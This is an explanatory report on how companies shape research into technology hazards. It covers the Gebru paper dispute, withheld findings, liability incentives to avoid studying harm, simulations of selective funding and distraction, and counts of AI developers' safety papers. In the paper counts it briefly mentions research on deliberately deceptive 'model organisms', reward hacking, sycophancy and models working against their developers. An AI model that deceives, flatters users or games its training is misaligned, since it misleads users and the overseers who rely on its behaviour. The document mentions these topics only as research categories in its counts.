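Google's best-known dispute of this kind was over a 2020 paper on the risks of large language models, which Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, wrote with colleagues inside and outside Google. They warned about the energy used in training, the biases in the training text, and how easily people mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for doing so and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet them. Google said it accepted her resignation, while Gebru says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, argued that the paper had ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased.

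*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes Gebru as refusing to retract published work, but her paper hadn't been published yet. It came out in March 2021 and became one of the most widely discussed papers on the subject. On her account, this was a failed attempt at suppression. The paper drew mostly on research that was already public, so Google couldn't have kept the underlying facts from anyone. The dispute may have had more effect on colleagues deciding what to write next, though nobody can count the papers they didn't start.

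Later in December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had begun asking researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying certain sensitive topics, such as software that analyses faces or emotions. Consultation at that stage can discourage researchers from starting a study. Reuters also reported that a manager had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one paper, advice that softens a finished study.

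In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former researchers described stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. A person close to DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year and didn't block papers on security vulnerabilities.

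Strauss and colleagues say that companies increasingly keep findings internal, and they see this as a sign that commercial competition is shaping AI research. The effect on knowledge of hazards depends on which findings are withheld. Delaying a paper on cheaper ways to train a model disadvantages competitors but deprives users of little information about danger. If DeepMind held back a comparison showing that Gemini was less safe than a competing model, users would lose information they could act on. The reported rules seem to cover both kinds of paper. OpenAI has faced a related complaint about its economic research.

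### Findings withheld for security

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they named no algorithms and said they were withholding their methods. The definition of suppression, read literally, would cover this, since both companies are hiding part of a finding.

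But publishing the methods could let attackers use them before banks and governments had replaced the affected systems. The companies told the US government, which had the power to respond, before they told the public. They also announced that the weaknesses exist and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are not affected. An organisation can switch to those standards without learning how the attack works.

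The interview in Germany was different because a report that strangers were propositioning children would have given abusers very little they didn't already know, and parents could have used it to decide whether to buy a headset. It makes sense to call a withheld finding suppressed when the people at risk would have been safer knowing it and withholding it mainly protects the company. By that test, the cryptographic findings don't look suppressed.

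The test is hard for outsiders to apply. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but a hospital's engineers can't check this, and without the names of the algorithms they can't tell which of their systems to replace first. Security and privacy are also convenient reasons to give. Meta cited children's privacy for deletions that Sattizahn says no privacy law required. An official body that sees the full finding can judge whether the reason is genuine and ask for publication once the danger has passed.

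### Why a company might prefer not to know

Research findings that a company keeps to itself may later become public. In March 2026, jurors in New Mexico watched a recorded deposition in which Zuckerberg faced questions about what Meta had learned from internal research on young users, as Lee (2026) reported. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The deal ended a trial over whether Meta had hidden or played down harm to minors, as Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* noted. The states also accused the products of being addictive, so the whole sum can't be attributed to the internal research, but any lawyer advising a technology company will have noticed the settlement.

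*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), by the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, describes how the law discourages manufacturers from studying whether their products cause harm. Someone who sues a chemical manufacturer over an illness normally has to prove that the chemical can cause that illness and that it did so in her case. If nobody has studied the chemical, she can't. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do the research, but a study that finds harm gives future plaintiffs the proof they need. Wagner proposed that when a manufacturer had skipped basic safety testing, courts should presume that its product caused the harm unless the manufacturer could prove otherwise.

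Margaret Berger, another legal scholar, went further the same year. In *Eliminating General Causation* (1997), she argued that a company should be liable for failing to develop and share important information about risks, even without proof that its product can cause the illness in question. One objection is that companies would pay for harm they didn't cause. David Bernstein (2006) raised it against a later proposal by Berger and Aaron Twerski, using the example of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Its maker withdrew it in 1983 amid many lawsuits over birth defects, although the scientific evidence did not show that it caused them. Bernstein argued that the manufacturer would have lost under the proposed rule even though the drug was safe. The objection is weaker against Wagner's version, because a manufacturer with good evidence could rebut the presumption, though it would still have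 to persuade a jury.

Ignorance probably protects an AI developer less than it protects a chemical manufacturer, because a chatbot's conversations can show much of what it did to a particular person, and a chemical leaves no such record. Strauss and colleagues mention lawsuits against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over claims that its bots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. A family in such a case may be able to show the jury what the bot wrote, even if nobody has studied the product. But the family can't show how often this happens to other users, because the developer has the logs and may never have analysed them. Strauss and colleagues add that releasing such records could expose companies to liability, which gives companies another reason to leave the records unexamined or keep them private.

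### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a study costs a developer 1 unit of money and has a 30 percent chance of finding harm. If it does, the developer can make a fix worth 10 to the business, but it will lose 20 if the finding comes out in a lawsuit or leak. That 20 is the additional loss from having known, beyond what an ignorant company would have paid. Write *q* for the chance of exposure. The expected value of the study, compared with doing nothing, is:

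−1 + 0.3 × (10 − 20*q*) = 2 − 6*q*

If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, the study is worth 1.4 and the developer should run it. If the chance is 60 percent, with the hazard and the quality of the study unchanged, the study is worth −1.6, and a developer that cares only about money will not run it. The break-even point is a chance of one third.

The study could lose money even if nobody outside could ever learn the result. If the fix would make the product less engaging, it might be worth only 2 to the business, and 0.3 × 2 is less than the study's cost of 1. Approval also depends on who decides. Product managers who wanted the fix might approve the study, but a lawyer whose job is to limit legal risk may count the cost and the possible loss and ignore the value of the fix. The study is then worth −1 − 6*q*, which is always negative.

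The formula also shows how better secrecy can lead to more research. If lawyers can keep a finding confidential, *q* falls and the study is more likely to pay for itself. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (2012), reaches a similar conclusion. Companies that may stay silent about bad results can have more reason to look for them, so a duty to disclose may reduce what they learn. Opening Meta's files through rulings like Judge Williams's tells the public about research already done, but it may also persuade other companies to do less. Polinsky and Shavell found that a duty to disclose doesn't discourage research under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless. In the example, if an ignorant company would have lost nearly as much as one that knew, the additional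 loss from knowing might be 5 instead of 20. The study would then be worth 2 − 1.5*q*, which is positive even if exposure is certain.

A penalty for not studying works in a similar way. Suppose a regulator charges the developer 2 for leaving the question unexamined. When the chance of exposure is 60 percent, running the study still has an expected value of −1.6, but not running it now has a value of −2, so the study is the better choice. The penalty works until the chance of exposure reaches two thirds. At 80 percent, the study has an expected value of −2.8, so the developer would rather pay the penalty.

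A developer that has to study a possible harm can choose a study that is unlikely to find it. It could survey users after a single day instead of a year, or leave out the questions about psychological harm. If such a study also costs 1 but has only a 5 percent chance of finding the harm, it is worth −1.1 when the chance of exposure is 60 percent, which is better for the developer than either the honest study or the penalty. Sattizahn made a similar objection to Meta's 180 studies, arguing that their number was irrelevant if Meta had designed them to avoid data on actual harm. A regulator would therefore need some say in how the developer designs the study, as well as proof that it ran one.

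## How selective funding can mislead a field of honest researchers

Studies that an industry pays for tend to favour that industry. In one review of nutrition research, cited in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), studies with only industry funding were seven times as likely as studies with none to report favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) point out in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* that, by the usual checks, industry-funded clinical research is at least as sound as independent research. Sloppy or dishonest work therefore does not easily explain the tendency.

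Philosophers of science have looked for ways a company could bias a field in which nobody cheats. The company could choose which researchers or which subjects to fund. An AI developer that did either could influence what people believe about a hazard without telling any researcher what to find.

### Choosing the researchers

Industrial selection means biasing a field by funding researchers whose honest methods already favour the funder. Holman and Bruner (2017) illustrate it in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* with antiarrhythmic drugs, which suppress irregular heartbeats. Irregular beats often come before a heart attack, so many doctors prescribed the drugs to try to prevent one. In 1989 the randomised Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of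 thousands.

Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who first proposed suppressing irregular beats, had warned in 1979 that the drugs could make them worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group tested drugs by counting deaths. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic about the drugs and measured whether they made the heartbeat more regular. Their trials took days or weeks, while counting deaths took years and cost far more.

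Drug companies looking for academic partners approached researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. The companies also held a conference on how the American drug regulator should evaluate the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring the prevention of cardiac deaths was "unreasonably expensive". Researchers with other views attended, but the organisers gave them no place on the programme.

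When Winkle noticed possible deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. That comes close to suppression, because it penalised him for what he had found, but Holman and Bruner don't describe anyone hiding or altering a result. Morganroth used the same methods before and after he began working with the companies. Their money let researchers like him publish a great deal, and they went on to write textbooks and sit on the regulator's advisory panels. By the mid-1980s some researchers without company funding were using the short-term measure too. Many of the industry-funded researchers later took leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger, which suggests they had been mistaken rather than corrupt.

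### A simulated field

The money could still have unconsciously affected the cardiologists' judgement, so Holman and Bruner simulated a field in which it couldn't. In their simulation, twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. On average, patients recover with probability 0.5 without treatment and 0.45 with the drug, so they do better without it.

Each researcher has her own way of deciding what counts as a recovery, so the success rates she observes differ somewhat from the true averages. The simulation draws her rates at random from a bell curve centred on those averages. One researcher might find that the drug works 40 percent of the time and another that it works 52 percent of the time, though both report exactly what they see.

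The simulation then repeats these steps:

1. Each researcher tests whichever option she currently thinks is better. Without outside money she runs between 50 and 100 trials a round, depending on how productive she is.
2. She revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She uses her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.
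3. The company funds everyone whose method makes the drug look better than its true average by more than a set margin. The funding pays for extra trials, 20 or 100 a round in the published runs.
4. With a probability of 2 percent, one researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives. The newcomer starts with random beliefs but copies her methods from an established researcher, and she is more likely to copy someone who runs many trials.

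The company's standard can be quite low. With a margin of 0.03, it funds anyone whose method shows the drug working more than 48 percent of the time. A researcher who observes a success rate of 49 percent for the drug and 50 percent for no treatment would get the money, even though her results slightly favour no treatment.

The last step, in which a newcomer copies an existing researcher's method, matters most in the long run. Suppose that 19 researchers remain after a departure and each runs 75 trials. The newcomer copies any one of them with probability 1/19, or 5.3 percent. If the company funds another 100 trials for one researcher, she runs 175 of the field's 1,525 trials. The chance that the newcomer copies her rises to 11.5 percent, and the chance for each of the others falls to 4.9 percent. If the company funds 100 extra trials for each of five researchers, they make up 26 percent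 of the field, but the newcomer copies one of them 45 percent of the time. A newcomer who does so then qualifies for company money herself, because she has inherited a method that the company likes.

In the simulations, even modest funding made the field significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding lowered the odds further. No researcher changed her methods or misreported a result. The company could have this effect only because researchers measured recovery in different ways, which let it choose which methods to fund.

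Even without the company, the whole field ended up preferring the worse option in many runs with a moderate variety of methods. Holman and Bruner also didn't estimate their numbers from cardiology, so the simulation shows that selection can mislead a field but not how much it misled cardiology. The simulated researchers take each other's results at face value, whereas real researchers argue about methods. A field should be harder to mislead if critics can persuade their colleagues to discount a poor measure, although Lown's warning in 1979 didn't prevent the disaster.

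In Holman and Bruner's simulations, public funding made the bias worse when it rewarded output. They added an agency that supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials a round. A researcher who manages 60 on her own gets nothing from it, but an equally able colleague who also manages 60 gets public money if the company pays for another 20. When the agency left company-funded trials out of its count, the field became considerably more accurate.

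Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that the simulated company sees each researcher's exact bias in advance, which no real funder could. In their own model, the company has to learn whom to fund. There are 100 scientists testing a true hypothesis that the company wants them to reject. The average scientist's study supports the hypothesis 55 percent of the time, but individual methods vary. Over 400 rounds, the company chooses whom to fund, sees the results, and becomes more likely to fund the scientists whose results suited it. It makes half its choices at random to avoid committing too early to a scientist who merely had a lucky start.

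The company still pulled the field away from the truth, and when methods varied enough, it could lead scientists to agree on the false conclusion. In this version nobody copies a mentor, and each scientist keeps the same method throughout. The bias comes entirely from which studies get done, so a company wouldn't have to wait for a generation of researchers to retire. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random weakened the effect. The company in this model can afford to fund everyone, so the model is a poor guide to what a company on a tight budget could achieve.

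### Choosing the subject

A company can also choose what researchers study without interfering with their methods. In industrial distraction, a company funds or promotes accurate research on other causes or harms to draw attention away from its own product. The tobacco industry used this technique early. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) recounts how the heads of the big American cigarette companies met in December 1953, after researchers had shown that painting mice with cigarette tar gave them cancer. The companies agreed to fight science with science, and in 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

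The committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who had shown convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work helped the cigarette companies by giving them another cause to point to. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) reports that the industry also promoted research on air pollution, coal smoke and even early marriage as causes of lung disease. The companies' own scientists had already linked smoking to disease, so the industry was suppressing some findings while it publicised others.

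Coca-Cola similarly funded research on exercise when the evidence that sugary drinks contribute to weight gain, diabetes and heart disease was already too strong to deny outright. It supported a research group called the Global Energy Balance Network, which promoted exercise as the best way to lose weight, and it publicised other people's research on exercise. Critics didn't accuse the scientists of fraud or bad work. In the middle of the twentieth century, food industries had also funded legitimate research on each other's products. The sugar industry paid for research on fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy groups paid for research on sugar and heart disease.

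O'Connor and Freeborn argue that accurate research can mislead people through a phenomenon called explaining away. If someone is sneezing and you learn that the pollen count is high, you have less reason to think she has a cold, although pollen doesn't prevent colds.

Their main example concerns a population whose obesity may rise because people drink a lot of soda, because they are sedentary, or both. Someone trying to work out the causes thinks there is an 80 percent chance that soda intake is high and, independently, an 80 percent chance that people are sedentary. Freeborn and O’Connor's preprint of *Industrial Distraction* gives her starting beliefs about how likely obesity is to rise in each case. She then reads accurate research showing that inactivity matters more than she had thought, and revises them:

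| High soda intake | Sedentary population | Chance that obesity rises, before | Chance after the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.95 |

The research says nothing about soda, but her estimate for soda without inactivity falls from 0.8 to 0.5. To see why, weight each case by its probability. Both causes are present with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, each one alone with probability 0.16, and neither with probability 0.04. Her overall estimate that obesity rises is therefore:

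0.64 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.836

O'Connor and Freeborn assume that the research doesn't change this total. Writing *x* for the new chance with soda alone:

0.64 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.9 + 0.16*x* + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.836

The first, second and last terms already add up to 0.756. That leaves 0.08 for soda alone, so *x* = 0.08/0.16 = 0.5.

The size of the drop depends heavily on the assumptions. If she had left the chance for both causes together at 0.9, the chance for soda alone would have fallen only to 0.7. If the research had also led her to raise her overall estimate from 0.836 to 0.884, the chance for soda alone wouldn't have fallen at all. O'Connor and Freeborn acknowledge that the problem has no single answer without an assumption about which beliefs stay fixed.

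The drop may also be a correction, since she may have been overestimating the effect of soda before she saw the research on exercise. She has been misled only if 0.8 was right for soda, and in that case her error was to underestimate how likely obesity was overall. The calculation shows how a reasonable person could come to blame a product less without learning anything about it, but it can't show that Coca-Cola's customers were misled, because that depends on what soda does.

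In a second version, the person is certain that obesity has risen and is trying to decide whether soda is a cause. She starts out 60 percent confident that it is. Taking the rise in obesity into account raises her confidence to 77 percent, and learning that inactivity is definitely a cause lowers it to 63. The distracting finding about inactivity removes most of the suspicion that the rise had added, but she still suspects soda slightly more than she did at the start.

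O'Connor and Freeborn expect companies to do better than chance at misleading people in this way. A company can publicise a lot about the other cause and little about its own product, and it can pick a cause the public isn't already thinking about. Newspapers may then overstate the results. People can also be misled without any plan, since journalists' tastes and social media algorithms affect which causes they hear about.

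Explaining away doesn't always help a company, because it requires two causes that can each do the harm largely on their own. Suppose a companion chatbot worsened depression only in people who were already isolated. A doctor who learned that a depressed user had been isolated should then suspect the chatbot more. A developer that publicised research on isolation would draw attention to the people its product endangered.

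Companies can also promote a remedy instead of another cause. The sugar industry publicised research into a vaccine against tooth decay, and cigarette companies sold filters. In O'Connor and Freeborn's example, someone who sees tooth decay rising is 93 percent sure that sugar is a cause, but only 75 percent sure if she believes an effective vaccine exists. This tactic usually requires a false or exaggerated claim about the remedy, because a remedy that worked would solve the problem. An industry can also publicise the side effects of a policy it dislikes. In the United States, politicians backed by the oil and gas industry have blamed offshore wind turbines for whale deaths. Scientists do have concerns about the turbines' effect on whales, but O'Connor and Freeborn think the benefits of wind power outweigh them.

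### Choosing which results to pass on

Research also misleads when a company passes on only part of it. In 1954 the tobacco committee sent a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. Weatherall and colleagues simulated this strategy too. In their model, scientists test a treatment that is slightly better than the alternative and share all their results. Policymakers hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the results that happen to favour the alternative. In many runs the policymakers became nearly certain that the worse treatment was better, even though the scientists reached the correct conclusion.

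Small studies make this easier. Suppose the better treatment works 55 percent of the time and the alternative 50 percent. About 26 percent of 10-patient studies will, by chance, show the better treatment working less than half the time. With 100 patients the figure is about 13 percent, and with 1,000 it is less than 0.1 percent. Twenty scientists honestly running one 10-patient study each would give the propagandist about five misleading results per round.

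Weatherall and colleagues found that passing on other people's favourable results was often more effective than commissioning studies and publishing only the favourable ones. It is also cheaper and less risky, because it involves no suppression, whereas a court could later uncover the studies a company commissioned and hid. Passing on results and selective funding also reinforce each other, since a company that funds methods likely to favour it will have more favourable results to pass on.

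### What the counts from social media show

Simulations can't show whether technology companies have had such effects on real research. The best evidence so far comes from research on social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They looked for authors who had been funded or employed by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, or had collaborated with those companies' employees. They counted only ties recent enough for the journal to require disclosure, which meant within three to five years.

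They found such ties in 49 percent of the articles, but only 20 percent of the articles mentioned any. Even among the 227 that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie. The true figures are probably higher. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the published CVs of the journals' academic editors, public records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. A public agency that tried to exclude company-funded work from its count, as in Holman and Bruner's simulation, would miss much of it if it relied on authors' disclosures.

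Company support also went to rather few people. Only 21 percent of the 1,210 authors had any tie, and the top 10 percent accounted for 79 percent of the years of funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more articles in these journals almost always had a tie. Of the 80 academic editors whom Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified, 34 percent had ties, as did 30 percent of the peer reviewers whose names were public. Articles with ties received roughly twice as much attention as the others from both academics and the public.

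This resembles the history of the heart drugs, in which a favoured minority became influential and then helped to judge everyone else's work. But the pattern would look much the same if companies approached researchers who were already famous, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues say their data can't distinguish the two explanations.

They also sorted the articles into five topics according to the earlier works each cited. If ties were unrelated to topic, about half the articles on each topic should have had one. That was roughly true for mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks. Ties were more common than expected in research on how people share misinformation, much of which consists of experiments on whether people will pass on false headlines. Few articles on platform dynamics, the study of how a platform's structure affects what spreads on it, had ties. Industry-tied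 work thus concentrated on what users do wrong, and there was little of it on the topic most likely to reveal harm from the platform's own design.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, a 2025 paper by several of the same researchers, describes other work with this emphasis on users. Facebook produced a study arguing that users were more responsible than its algorithm for political polarisation. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels meant to discourage people from sharing false posts. The paper calls this industrial distraction. Nudges may well help, but a researcher testing a warning label isn't asking whether the platform should have recommended the post.

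The pattern is only a correlation. Companies may have picked people who already studied users, which would be industrial selection. Or researchers may have changed topics after they began working with a company, which would be an ordinary conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

Another possible explanation is limited access to data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* notes that companies mostly share data about what users do, which show little about how recommendation algorithms work. Researchers interested in platforms may therefore have had less reason to work with the companies, even if nobody there disliked their topic.

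Team size could matter too, because an article counts as having a tie if any one of its authors does. If the 21 percent of authors with ties were spread at random, about half of all three-author articles would include at least one of them. A topic that attracts larger teams would therefore show more ties even if no company cared about it. Companies also don't seem to avoid every subject that is dangerous to them. Teenagers' mental health has caused Meta serious legal trouble, but ties were about as common there as in the field as a whole. Companies might have supported mental health researchers whose methods tend to find little harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared topics, not findings, so their study can't show whether this happened.

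*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* gives examples of how methods could do this. Many experiments ask people to give up a platform for a few weeks and then measure whether they feel better. If the harm builds up over years, a short break may not undo it, and the experiment will find little effect. In one project, Meta agreed to give four outside laboratories data on teenage users but barred them from requesting the specific posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that such posts mattered. Eating-disorder-related content made up 10.5 percent of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3 percent for other teenagers. The laboratories could do excellent work with their data and still be unable to detect harm from particular posts.

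In *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (October 2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor wrote that newly released court documents contained explicit plans by Meta to bias studies through their design. She found these more worrying than the plan to discredit a critic, which had attracted most of the press coverage. If she reads the documents correctly, at least some of this influence was deliberate. O'Connor also co-authored the distraction model, the tobacco simulations and both papers on technology research, so much of the case rests on the work of one small group of scholars. Bak-Coleman and colleagues haven't released the data behind their counts, for privacy reasons, which makes the counts harder to check.

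### Hiring and computing power in place of grants

Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* reports that 84 percent of computer science professors have at least some industry funding. But one reader commented beneath the article that companies spend far more on hiring researchers than on sponsoring conferences. AI developers can select research by choosing whom to hire and how much computing power each team gets, so it matters which assumptions of the models of selective funding still hold inside a company.

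AI developers can favour some researchers over others even more than the company in Holman and Bruner's simulation can. In the simulation, a researcher without company money still runs at least 50 trials a round, but an AI researcher without a developer's computing power or conversation logs may be unable to do some studies at all. If ten of 19 researchers worked at developers and produced 175 units of output each, while the other nine produced 75 each, a newcomer would copy someone at a developer 72 percent of the time. If the outsiders could produce only 10 units each, that would rise to 95 percent. The effect is weaker for questions that anyone can study with a public chatbot, because outsiders keep most of their output.

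A developer can also learn more easily than a drug company which researchers suit it. Its managers can read proposals and early drafts, and can move staff or computing power before any result is published. The objection that the company in Holman and Bruner's model knows too much is therefore less serious for AI developers.

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, suggested in another comment on the Princeton article that companies may not control the agenda at all, because they have hired so many professors that academically minded researchers may be setting it. He added that academia, industry and government agree on many priorities, such as making AI systems more reliable and secure. He may be right about who sets the agenda, but that wouldn't rule out industrial selection. Morganroth also set his own agenda, and the companies only had to choose him. Similarly, an AI developer that lets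 its researchers follow their interests has still chosen which researchers to hire.

The models assume that money doesn't affect a researcher's judgement, which fits employees less well. An employee has a manager who can tell her to drop a topic, and she may avoid proposing one that would hurt her career. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, scientists at technology companies generally sign extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. The simulated researchers, by contrast, share every result with the colleagues they are in contact with. Inside a developer, selection probably operates alongside discouragement and suppression, and it may be hard to tell afterwards which of them was responsible. If nobody at a company studies dependence, the company may have hired nobody who was interested in it, or interested employees may have learned not to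 propose it.

The simulated company also wants only one answer, whereas a developer has mixed interests. A developer loses customers if its model leaks their data or gives dangerous instructions, so it has good reason to hire people who will find those faults. Competition could also help, since one AI developer might pay for research showing that another's model is unsafe, just as the egg and dairy industries paid for research on sugar. But no developer would gain much from showing that humanlike chatbots in general make people dependent, because the finding would damage its own product too.

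Explaining away applies to AI only where either of two causes could explain the same harm. A developer could benefit from research showing that distressed users were lonely before they began talking to its chatbot, if loneliness alone could explain the distress. Research on biological weapons is no reason to think that chatbots cause less distress. It could distract from the distress only by taking up attention, staff or money, which these models don't cover.

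The simulations also assume that everyone is already studying the same question. They show how a field can reach the wrong answer, whereas undone science leaves it with no answer. Weatherall and colleagues argue that industrial selection can work on topics as well as methods, and newcomers could plausibly copy a productive mentor's subject along with her techniques. But none of these simulations includes a topic that nobody studies, so they support only indirectly the idea that selection leaves hazards unexamined.

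## What AI developers publish about hazards, counted

Several groups of researchers have counted what AI developers publish to find hazards that the developers leave unstudied. The method takes little work and outsiders can check it, but the results depend heavily on which documents are counted. A count of research papers misses tests that appear only in a system card, the safety report that a developer issues with a new model, while a count of system cards misses studies published a year later.

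### A first count of safety papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on building AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of accident or misuse. They found 80 from January 2022 to July 2024 and assigned each to the one approach that fitted it best.

Almost two thirds of the papers took one of two approaches. Thirty-one were about getting better human feedback for training models, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. Ten papers were about making models behave reliably on unusual inputs, and nine were about testing for dangerous abilities. Only one paper was mainly about "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise troublesome to try out safety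 methods on. No paper dealt with the dangers of several AI systems interacting, or with limiting the damage from a model that works against its developer.

Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. Human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful. The researchers expected companies to have little reason to do more work on model organisms, interactions between AI systems, or systems that are safe by design. These forecasts were tentative and left out the values of the companies' leaders and staff, which might lead a company to do more than its commercial interests require.

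Errors in the code caused the first version of the count to omit some relevant papers, and Delaney and colleagues corrected those errors in September 2024. The smallest categories are also sensitive to single papers, since a second paper on model organisms would have doubled that category's total. The main limitation for the question of neglected hazards is that Delaney and colleagues set out to study large-scale risks, so they would have excluded a paper on biased hiring tools or dependence on chatbots. Because the count covers how three companies divided their published work on large-scale risks, it can't show whether those companies neglected present harms.

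### Papers on risks in everyday use

Strauss and colleagues included research on what happens after a model's release. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, all with authors at the five companies or six universities they compared. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, but it had no papers from Anthropic, so they gathered Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' websites.

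The researchers first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing" to find the safety research. They then used a language model to select the papers that were about making AI safer or more reliable, which left 1,178. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI employees among its four authors counted as half a paper for OpenAI. After this adjustment, the companies had 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities had 3,578.

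By this count, companies put a larger share of their published research into safety than universities did, about 16 percent compared with 12 percent. Strauss and colleagues criticize the kind of safety research companies did. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, while universities did most of the influential work on ethics and bias. Only four papers in the collection addressed the moderation and filtering systems that companies put around a model, although companies rely heavily on these systems to control released chatbots.

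Strauss and colleagues then searched all the papers for words related to eight kinds of risk or high-stakes use. The table gives their adjusted counts, along with rates per 1,000 papers calculated from the totals above.

| Area | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Share that was safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 | 26% |
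| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 | 38% |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 | 55% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 | 18% |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 85% |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 38% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 28% |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 94% |

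Altogether, 67 company papers (4 percent of the total) and 217 university papers (6 percent) touched on at least one of these areas. The rows add up to slightly more, presumably because a few papers match more than one search. Strauss and colleagues concluded that companies severely neglect the risks of AI in use.

The 4 percent is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, most of which are not about hazards, and not a share of their safety research. The companies had 255 safety papers after adjustment, and 67 is about a quarter of that. The universities had 438, and 217 is about half. These fractions aren't shares of safety research either, because many of the papers that matched a search were not safety papers. Only 18 percent of the finance papers were. For example, a paper on using a language model to summarise financial news would match the word "financial" even if it didn't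 discuss the risk of losing money.

The keyword search also misses relevant work. The published list for effects on behaviour includes "persuasion", "addictive", "sycophancy" (a model's tendency to agree with its user) and "reward hacking" (finding ways to score well in training without doing what the trainers wanted). It doesn't include "loneliness", "companion" or "dependence". Strauss and colleagues report that none of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots, but a search with this list could easily overlook such a paper.

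The comparison with universities further weakens the case against the companies. Nearly all of the companies' shortfall is in medicine and misinformation. In the other six areas combined, the rate is about 3.5 percent for companies and 3.2 percent for universities. The gap in medicine isn't surprising, since several of the six universities have medical schools. Relative to their output, companies published twice as much on accuracy as universities did. One more company paper on behaviour would have put the companies slightly ahead in that area too.

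The counts suggest that very few researchers at any of the eleven institutions were publishing on some of these risks. They don't show that companies neglect most of the risks more than universities do. University researchers lack the conversation logs that many of these studies would need, so the scarcity of papers doesn't mean the questions are unimportant. The few company papers drew roughly as many citations as the much larger number of university papers.

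The count omits some of the companies' work. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards and didn't collect papers from Meta's website. Their data also lacked the main record of an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. The omission of system cards matters most for behaviour, because companies discuss the risk of persuasion in them. If a company tested every new model for persuasion but published the results only in system cards, the count would include none of those tests.

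### What developers report when they release a model

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined the release documents that Strauss and colleagues had left out. Their paper, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It compares 186 reports that accompanied new models with 248 later sources, mainly studies and public rankings by outsiders. Most of the reports came from companies, and a few from universities, non-profits and government bodies.

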